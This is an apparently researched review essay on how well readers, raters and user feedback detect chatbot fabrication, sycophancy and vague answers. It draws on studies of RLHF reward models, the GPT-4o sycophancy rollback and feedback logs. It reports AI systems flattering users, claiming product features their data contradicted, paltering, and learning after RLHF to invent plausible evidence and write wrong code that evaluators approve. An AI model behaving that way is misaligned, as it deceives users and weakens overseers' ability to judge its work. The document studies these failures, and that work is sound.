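|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Same facts and dose | Same facts and dose | Doesn't fit |
| Invented trial | The country, year or numbers change | Same conclusion, but the trial may change | Doesn't fit |
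| Agreeing | Still recommends vitamin C | Now says that it doesn't prevent colds | Doesn't fit |
| General wellness | Similar advice | Similar advice | Fits "Why am I always tired in January?" |

In this idealised case, each failure leaves a different pattern, but most of the evidence lies outside the original reply. The wellness reply is the exception because the failure is visible in its text, which gives no dose and could answer a dozen other questions.

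Skill can't always make up for missing evidence. The agreeing reply would have the same wording whether the model was pleasing the user or repeating a popular misconception. If 70% of such replies came from the misconception and 30% from sycophancy, a reader could do no better than answer "misconception" every time and be wrong about 30% of them.

Asking the question as a sceptic would separate those two causes, but the misconception would pass all three comparisons because the model would repeat it, defend it to the sceptic and give an answer specific to vitamin C. Readers can't use the comparisons to distinguish a stable falsehood from the truth, so someone still has to check the facts.

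Random variation can also look like sycophancy. If the believer hears about Norwegian nurses and the sceptic about Danish ones, the difference may have nothing to do with their opinions. A fair comparison needs several answers for each user, to see whether answers differ more between the two users than for the same user. Some sycophancy, such as calling every question brilliant, doesn't depend on the user's opinion, so comparing the two users' answers won't reveal it.

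### When one answer is enough

Readers can spot some failures without any comparison. One of Dou and colleagues' examples converts £1,000 into $18,868, which a reader can reject without knowing the exact exchange rate. Excessive praise is also fairly easy to identify, as Rehani and colleagues' readers showed. These cases probably make people too confident that they can diagnose the rest.

In a longer conversation, a reader may see a model reverse its answer after the user objects without giving a reason, and can then compare the two versions. Even then, it can be difficult to classify what happened. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two expert coders used the same codebook to label what became of a model's claim after a user disagreed, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.54. For example, if a model restates its claim more weakly, the coders have to decide whether it has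 given way.

### The Bullshit Index

Researchers with access to the model can use another kind of evidence. Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index measures how closely a model's claims follow its own estimates of what is true:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between p, the probability the model gives to a statement being true, and y, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if the model claims it is false. The researchers get p by asking the model a separate multiple-choice question and reading the probability it assigns to each option. They call p the model's belief, which here means only that probability.

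Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Claims about the four statements | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |

When the claims are true, false, true, false, the average belief is 0.55 for the statements the model calls true and 0.45 for those it calls false. Its claims have little to do with its beliefs, so the index is high. When the model reverses every belief, the index is as low as when it is sincere, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes these two cases. If a model says "true" to everything, its claims don't vary, so r and the index are undefined. This is a problem for studying sycophancy, since a model might agree with every statement its users make.

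The index is calculated over a set of claims, so it can't be computed for a single answer. But p, the model's estimate of the probability that a claim is true, could still help to diagnose an individual falsehood. If a model tells the user that vitamin C prevents colds and p is 0.9, the likely cause is a misconception. If p is 0.1, the claim conflicts with the model's own estimate, and pleasing the user is one possible reason. However, the reader sees only the claim, y, and not p. Liang and colleagues caution that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index currently suits fairly simple tasks.

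### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would give lay readers one answer at a time and ask them to label it as sound, made-up, sycophantic or empty. For each question, researchers would prepare all four kinds of answer, match them for length, and show each reader only one. Experts would check the facts, and researchers would use the three comparisons to confirm that each defective answer had only the intended failure. For a smaller set of answers with two defects, readers could tick a separate box for each failure they saw.

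Every question would have to include the user's opinion, or readers could rule out sycophancy whenever the opinion was missing. The user should also be right about half the time, so that readers couldn't score well by treating all agreement as sycophantic.

The results would go into a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often readers give each label to each kind of answer. The numbers below are invented to show how it would work.

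| True type | Labelled sound | Labelled made-up | Labelled sycophantic | Labelled empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Made-up | 60% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| Sycophantic | 55% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Empty | 45% | 15% | 5% | 35% |

With equal numbers of each type, these readers reject 47% of the defective answers and 20% of the sound ones, which gives a d' of about 0.8 for detection. They correctly label 57% of the defective answers they reject, compared with about 33% if they had assigned the same labels at random, so they have some ability to identify the type of failure they notice.

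But the "made-up" column shows that readers use this label too freely. They apply it to 30% of the invented answers and to 20% of the sycophantic and empty ones combined, which gives a d' of only about 0.3 for telling invention from the other two failures. A developer who trusted their reports of hallucination would spend a lot of effort on the wrong problem.

With 200 readers judging 12 answers each, every row would contain 600 judgements. That is enough to estimate a figure of 30% to within about 4 percentage points, though allowing for each reader's habits would make the estimate somewhat less precise. The researchers could also split readers into three groups: one given only the label names, one also given definitions and examples, and one given all of that plus the model's answers when someone repeated the question or took the opposite view. If definitions and examples were enough to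 improve the sorting, readers had mainly lacked the concepts. If only the extra answers helped, readers had understood the labels but couldn't apply them from text alone.

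## What does training on users' approval do to failures that users miss?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In principle, it does nothing to correct failures that raters miss, and it encourages failures that they like. Experiments with small models support this, although critics have found serious flaws in the best-known experiment. The size of the effect in current commercial models is unclear.

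### What users approve of

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two sycophantic versions had to support the user, one gently and the other even at the expense of the facts. A baseline version got no special instructions.

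The researchers tested each version on TruthfulQA questions while a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version and then rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
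|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that best kept its correct answers got the lowest ratings, and people also trusted it less than the baseline. But nobody rated a wrong answer, because the policy questions they saw had no correct answer. Accuracy was measured in a separate test. The instructions probably changed the model's tone too, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Still, a developer who chose the version with the best ratings would have rejected the most reliable of the four.

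The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the baseline. The baseline already sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so there is no sign that the objective version was less useful.

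Some people prefer a falsehood even when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events. The instructions explained that one reply admitted it might not know the answer and the other gave false information. People chose the false reply in 70% of 355 comparisons. A second group of 80 people, who then had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, chose the false reply 68% of the time. Participants said that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence. They may have picked the reply that looked more like an answer because nothing important depended on their choice, but the same is usually true for users who click a thumbs-up.

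### How approval becomes a reward

In the usual form of RLHF, raters see pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Finally, developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

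Suppose two replies to the vitamin C question are equally good, except that one cites the invented Norwegian trial. If no rater notices that the trial is invented and none is impressed by the citation, raters split evenly between the replies. Both replies then get the same score, so training doesn't penalize the model for the invention.

Now suppose that a share *h* of raters notice the invention and choose the other reply, while a share *q* of the remaining raters prefer the reply with the trial. The invented trial will earn a higher score if

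(1 − h) × q > 1/2

In the 2024 experiment on made-up answers, readers without a warning rejected 25% of subtle fabrications and 48% of gross ones. If raters reject them at the same rates, most raters will prefer a subtle fabrication when more than two thirds of those who don't reject it like it. For a gross fabrication, that share must exceed 96%. A subtle fabrication that looks like evidence is therefore more likely to survive training than an absurd one, although raters who see two answers side by side may notice more than those readers did.

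Training can also turn a mild preference among raters into a very common behaviour. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point by applying a penalty of strength β. If the replies differ only in one feature, full optimisation multiplies the odds of that feature by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β. For example, if 60% of raters prefer replies with an invented trial (odds of 1.5) and β is 0.1, the odds of an invented trial are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If 5% of replies contained one before training, 75% would afterwards. If raters were evenly split, the figure would stay at 5%.

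Training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once. Even so, a small bias in the ratings does not guarantee a small bias in the model.

### Do people's choices favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first substantial evidence that people favour replies that match their beliefs. The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowd workers' choices that the AI company Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected which reply the worker chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage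 points. Workers also favoured truthful replies.

The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

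This test was hard because the researchers had picked the most persuasive agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. But it was made easier by the fact that the workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, since people seem to notice sycophancy more easily in someone else's conversation than in their own.

Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. During training, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

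More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less general than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to measure how far replies in three collections of human choices validated the user, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid.

| Collection | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable |
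|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing replies to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims, as a good assistant should.

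However, Chatbot Arena users also favoured agreement when they were wrong. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected reply was. The difference was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. This fits the idea that people judge agreement less critically in their own conversations, although the datasets also differ in topics and instructions.

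Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even reasonable choices can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreeing with the user is good in general, and reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

### Defects that raters don't like

A reward model can also favour defects that people dislike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features while changing as little else as possible. One specific answer about the benefits of exercise became "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four open reward models.

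On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a reply that had one of the features (a correlation of −0.12), but the reward models were moderately more likely to choose it (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. They chose sycophantic replies about as often as people did.

This matters most for empty fluency. Even if raters can recognise a vague answer when they see it beside a specific one, the reward model may still score the vague one higher. But the questions used to test vagueness were mostly about language-technology research, so the result may not apply to everyday requests such as how to sleep better.

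The reward models' training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was better organised or contained more information, but the reward model learns only which answer they chose, not why. It can therefore learn to score lists highly whether or not they contain anything useful. If raters could say exactly what was wrong with the answer they rejected, developers could use that to check for such shortcuts, but a choice between two answers doesn't record their reasons.

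### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to detect errors. They compared each model before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem.

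The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

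The researchers scored outputs automatically during training rather than using human raters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, an output earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

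| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators rejected fell from 59% to 35%. Their overall error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss would give. The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators' approval of their outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

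The evaluators do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for those it wrote before). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

Evaluators' explanations suggest how the outputs changed. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then defended the other. After training, the evidence it invented was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators'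 own tests, even when the code was wrong.

### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training was too unrealistic to support the original paper's conclusions. In the reading task, the software cut off each story so early that, they estimated, the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were given none of the story, so they couldn't identify the right answers. On those questions, training could therefore only make the model's answers more persuasive.

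The critics reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. When they gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer model (Llama 3.1) and asked it to reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

This rerun covered one of the three settings, and the critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming task had milder flaws. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, but it rests on only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

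According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters also have limited information and can't check every answer against a long source. The team also pointed out that it had never told the model to deceive or deliberately rewarded deception.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model but less so for the chatbot. A reward model without access to the story is a fair stand-in for a user who has only the text of an answer. But withholding the story from the chatbot leaves it no way to be right, whereas a real chatbot often could give the correct answer if training encouraged it to. The most informative experiment would give the full story to the chatbot but not to the reward model, and neither team reports one. Without that experiment, the reading results show that training in unfavourable conditions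 can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has already caused such problems in commercial systems. In one well-known case, user feedback contributed to sycophancy in a GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering.

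### A shopping assistant that says yes

*Machine Bullshit*, the source of the Bullshit Index, reports a clearer experiment. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant whose customers could see the prices of three products but had to ask about their features. The researchers gave the assistant product data that showed the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or did neither. They counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

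| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, a model from 2024, and the older Llama-2-7b changed similarly. A separate multiple-choice test suggested that the assistant's internal estimates were still fairly accurate after training, but its claims no longer followed them closely.

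The paper also reports that other defects became more common, with increases of 58% for paltering (true but misleading statements), 56% for unverified claims, 40% for empty rhetoric and 27% for weasel words, apparently in percentage points. The increases were only 4% to 10% on two tests that did not involve this kind of shopping. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on how well customers' purchases met their needs, but paltering did more harm after training than before.

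However, a language model gave the "human feedback" in this experiment. The models tested came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the customers, chose what to buy and rated the assistant. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training rewards the approval of a customer who can't check the facts, but not whether real customers would have approved of the same replies. The studies of made-up answers suggest that many would.

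### Correcting the reward

Developers stopped relying on human ratings alone some time ago. The reward model for Claude 2, for example, combined people's judgements of helpfulness with an AI's judgements of harmlessness. The studies here don't show how much weight laboratories give users' ratings in their current models, but they test several ways to reduce the problem, which suit different failures.

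The most direct remedy for made-up facts is to reward answers that someone has checked. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This works well for programs with thorough tests and questions with known answers, but it is much harder for a question about a rare drug interaction, where a rater would need time and expertise to tell which answer is right.

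Another approach is to ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customer what would happen after the purchase, for example that a television lacked the promised 8K resolution, and only then asked for a rating. With immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied during training while their purchases got worse. Both improved when the ratings were delayed. Liang and colleagues also report better results for real users.

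Delayed ratings catch a failure only if the user can discover it. A buyer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution, but someone who takes vitamin C and has no colds that winter can't tell whether the tablets helped. In the spring, she may even rate the sycophantic answer higher than she did at first.

Developers can try to reduce stylistic defects by changing the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers and rewrote the losing answer to make it vaguer, wordier or more flattering, to train the reward model against each defect. Its disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 41% to 44%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this rise to overcorrection, because their reward models had already chosen sycophantic replies less often than people did. If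 people like flattery too much, a reward model that penalises it more than they do may be an improvement, even though it agrees with them less.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user is wrong. This could weaken the link between agreement and reward without discouraging agreement when the user is right.

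Replacing human raters with AI judges does not reliably solve the problem by itself. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges, all from 2024 or 2025, chose the sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The Meta team also found that the judge's instructions matter. They looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement, and trained a small model with instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. With randomly chosen values, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

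Evidence on newer models is mixed. GPT-5.4-mini often sided with users in Naveed and Fain's tests, but three other models from 2026 showed almost no overall deference in tests by Isley and colleagues. The prompt can also affect how a model behaves after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

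## Can flags and complaints from many users catch what one reader misses?

Feedback from many users can show that a new version of a model has a problem. It is much less useful for catching a particular bad answer, because usually only one person sees that answer. When users like the failure, collecting more ratings makes it look better, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

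OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments involving the model's memory of users, and a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

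OpenAI's usual tests before release generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and their ratings and usage are compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

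The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, users complained on social media about the chatbot's overexcited replies and posted examples. Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

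So ratings probably helped cause the fault, and they didn't reveal it before release. How much they contributed is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also doesn't say whether public complaints or its own data led it to act. Over that weekend it was monitoring early use and internal signals that included user feedback, so ratings may have helped expose the fault once everyone had the update.

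### Why people liked it and then complained

In its first statement, quoted by CTV News, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy being called brilliant once and find it tiresome by the twentieth time, but a thumbs-up on the first reply records only the enjoyment.

Public posts also let people see the model's replies to strangers. A user in the A/B test who got a gushing reply could assume she had asked a good question. That explanation is much less convincing once she has seen the same praise for other people's ordinary questions. The posts make readers outside observers, who seem to recognise sycophancy more easily.

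Ratings and complaints also measure different things. Suppose an update makes 60 of every 100 users slightly happier and makes 10 others furious. Thumbs ratings will improve, but most posts about the update will come from the 10 furious users.

One success doesn't make public complaint a reliable way to catch these problems. The April update was a sudden and obvious change, but if a model became slightly more agreeable every month, users would have no clear earlier version to compare it with. People also complain about many updates, and nobody seems to have counted how often they are right.

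### What one dislike is worth

In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues on made-up answers, participants disliked 28% of the subtly false answers and 10% of the genuine ones, averaged over people who did and didn't see a warning. If 100 of every 1,000 chatbot answers were subtly wrong, users who behaved like those participants would dislike about 28 of the wrong answers and 94 of the 900 sound ones. About 23% of the disliked answers would therefore be wrong.

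That is useful to a developer with limited time. An expert who checks 1,000 disliked answers should find about 230 errors, compared with 100 in a random sample. But the expert would not see 72% of the wrong answers. If only 2% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, about 5% of the disliked answers would be wrong.

Likes are even less useful. The participants liked 52% of the subtly false answers and 71% of the genuine ones. In the same example, 7.5% of the liked answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

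### Most users don't click

The participants in that experiment had the buttons in front of them as part of a paid task. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant at work. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) similarly analysed logs from a large Chinese AI assistant.

| Signal | Where | How common |
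|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Google coding assistant | 0.6% of turns |
| Positive or negative wording in the next message | Google coding assistant | About 8% of turns |
| Dislike button | Chinese assistant | 65 in 40,000 conversations |
| Complaint in the chat | Chinese assistant | 199 in 40,000 conversations |
| Repeated or rephrased request | Chinese assistant | 15,110 in 40,000 conversations |

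Suppose an assistant gives one answer in each of a million conversations, and 100,000 of those answers are subtly wrong. At the Chinese assistant's rate, users would click "dislike" about 1,600 times. If 23% of those dislikes were for wrong answers, as in the earlier example, users would flag about 370 errors, or fewer than one in 250.

When a user stops replying, it is hard to tell whether they were satisfied. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because people often leave once they have what they want. But unhappy users leave too. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to the complaint.

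An assistant's makers can get more data by reading what users type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, and its label matched human judgement in 75% of the cases they checked. The developers who used the assistant were also slightly less likely to be using it a month later if their messages had been more negative (a correlation of 0.15). However, tone measures satisfaction, and as Nam and colleagues point out, a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one that they don't understand.

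### When numbers help

If 101 people independently judge the same answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it means that adding people strengthens whatever tendency each of them has to be right or wrong.

A majority vote would catch fewer made-up facts than a single reader, because each reader catches them less than half the time. In the 2024 experiment, unwarned readers rejected 25% of the subtle fabrications and 48% of the gross ones. A majority of 101 such readers would reject almost none of the subtle ones and about 37% of the gross ones.

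But a majority threshold discards most of the information in the votes. A developer who knows that readers normally dislike 10% of genuine answers can look for answers with a higher dislike rate. With 101 readers per answer, flagging every answer that at least 18 of them dislike would catch about 99% of the subtle fabrications and wrongly flag about 2% of the genuine answers.

Those figures are optimistic because they assume every false answer has the same 28% chance of a dislike from each reader. An answer that repeats a common misconception may get hardly any dislikes, however many people see it. The figures also assume that readers judge independently, which forum users don't do once they have seen each other's comments.

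The larger obstacle is that chats are private. When a chatbot invents a Norwegian trial for one user, nobody else sees the answer, so it has one rater instead of 101. The next person who asks may get a Danish trial. Developers can pool ratings of a model version, which millions of people use, but not of an answer that appeared only once.

If a new version gave subtly wrong answers 15% of the time instead of 10%, the share of rated answers that people dislike would rise from 12.1% to 13.0% at the 2024 rates. A developer would need about 23,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If users rate 0.6% of answers, each version would have to give about 3.8 million answers to collect that many ratings, which is feasible for a popular chatbot.

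Even then, the developer would know only that dislikes had increased. More errors could cause that, but so could a colder tone or a change in who clicks. If the new version flattered people more, dislikes might fall. A larger sample would then make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### What the feedback is about

Hong and colleagues sorted 1,000 cases of negative feedback by cause. Verbosity or redundancy accounted for 34%, incomplete work for 25% and misunderstanding the user for 12%. Factual errors made up 11% and unreliable information another 10%. Only 2% of the answers were not informative enough. The study had no category for sycophancy.

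Claude Opus 4.7 inferred these reasons from the conversations, and people then checked the categories; the users didn't give the reasons themselves. Taken at face value, the reasons suggest that users object to padding far more than to invention. That would be surprising, because padding improved ratings in the peer-review trial, but people who need an answer to get on with something may have less patience for extra words than people evaluating a document. However, the answers with negative feedback were only about 12% longer on average than those with positive feedback. Sycophancy may be missing because users seldom dislike it, or because the model didn't recognise it.

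A stranger's opinion is hard to infer from a transcript. Hong and colleagues asked three people with customer-service experience to judge whether feedback had been positive or negative. The three were right 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users' later messages in long conversations were usually feedback on the previous reply, counting rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback. Most of the feedback was negative, and some of the rare praise was for complying with requests the model should have refused. When Liu and colleagues used the content of negative feedback to write better training answers, the trained model improved on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

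In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make the strongest case for listening to users. They planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a database command. They then asked two models to improve the answers, varying how much simulated feedback the models received.

| What the feedback contained | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
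|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong with it | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A flag alone helped a little, and a description of the problem helped more, which is some evidence that diagnosing the problem is useful. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always accurate, unlike real complaints.

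The team also tested real feedback from chat logs. A model judged that 48% of it would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. With the general feedback, the share of issues fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

Those gains are harder to interpret, because "fixed" here means that the new answer did what the user asked. A model that complied with a mistaken complaint would count as improved, even though it was only being sycophantic. The AI judge that decided whether an issue was fixed also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations (kappa of 0.24, versus 0.81 on the planted errors).

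Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can't fully replace users. In some of the planted-error cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had feedback. A stronger model that was shown both the corrected and uncorrected versions preferred the corrected one only 55% of the time. Users may therefore notice some errors that automated checks miss, and a developer who relies on an AI judge to decide whether feedback is useful may wrongly conclude that it isn't.

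### Ratings from people who have been misled

The most direct evidence on how users rate harmful agreement comes from Anthropic's data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The classifier searched for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare.

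Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message it had drafted. Many of these users said they regretted it.

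As with delayed ratings, users can rate a reply down for harm only after they discover the harm, and someone who came to believe a conspiracy theory with the chatbot's encouragement may be grateful. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply, and people who click the rating buttons may differ from those who don't. The classifier also makes mistakes. Still, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they examined.

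They also warn that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to report, so other problems can make up a growing share of the feedback without becoming more common.

### What people complain about in public

Public complaints mostly concern errors that anyone could see. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps for keywords such as "made up" and "makes no sense", and found 20,000 candidates. They read the 1,000 that an algorithm ranked highest and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination. Of these, 38% concerned incorrect facts, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant output and 15% fabricated information.

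The examples include an avatar with three hands and a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England. Reviewers are unlikely to report a subtly wrong dose, because they would have to know it was wrong. The search terms covered falsehood and confusion but not flattery, so the study doesn't measure how often people complain about sycophancy.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classified 58% of the problems that users reported with several chatbots as validity and reliability problems. This category covers invented facts, inconsistent performance and failure to understand the task. One user cited a legal case in which testimony referred to academic articles that didn't exist. People find errors like that by looking up the references, which they can't do from the text alone.

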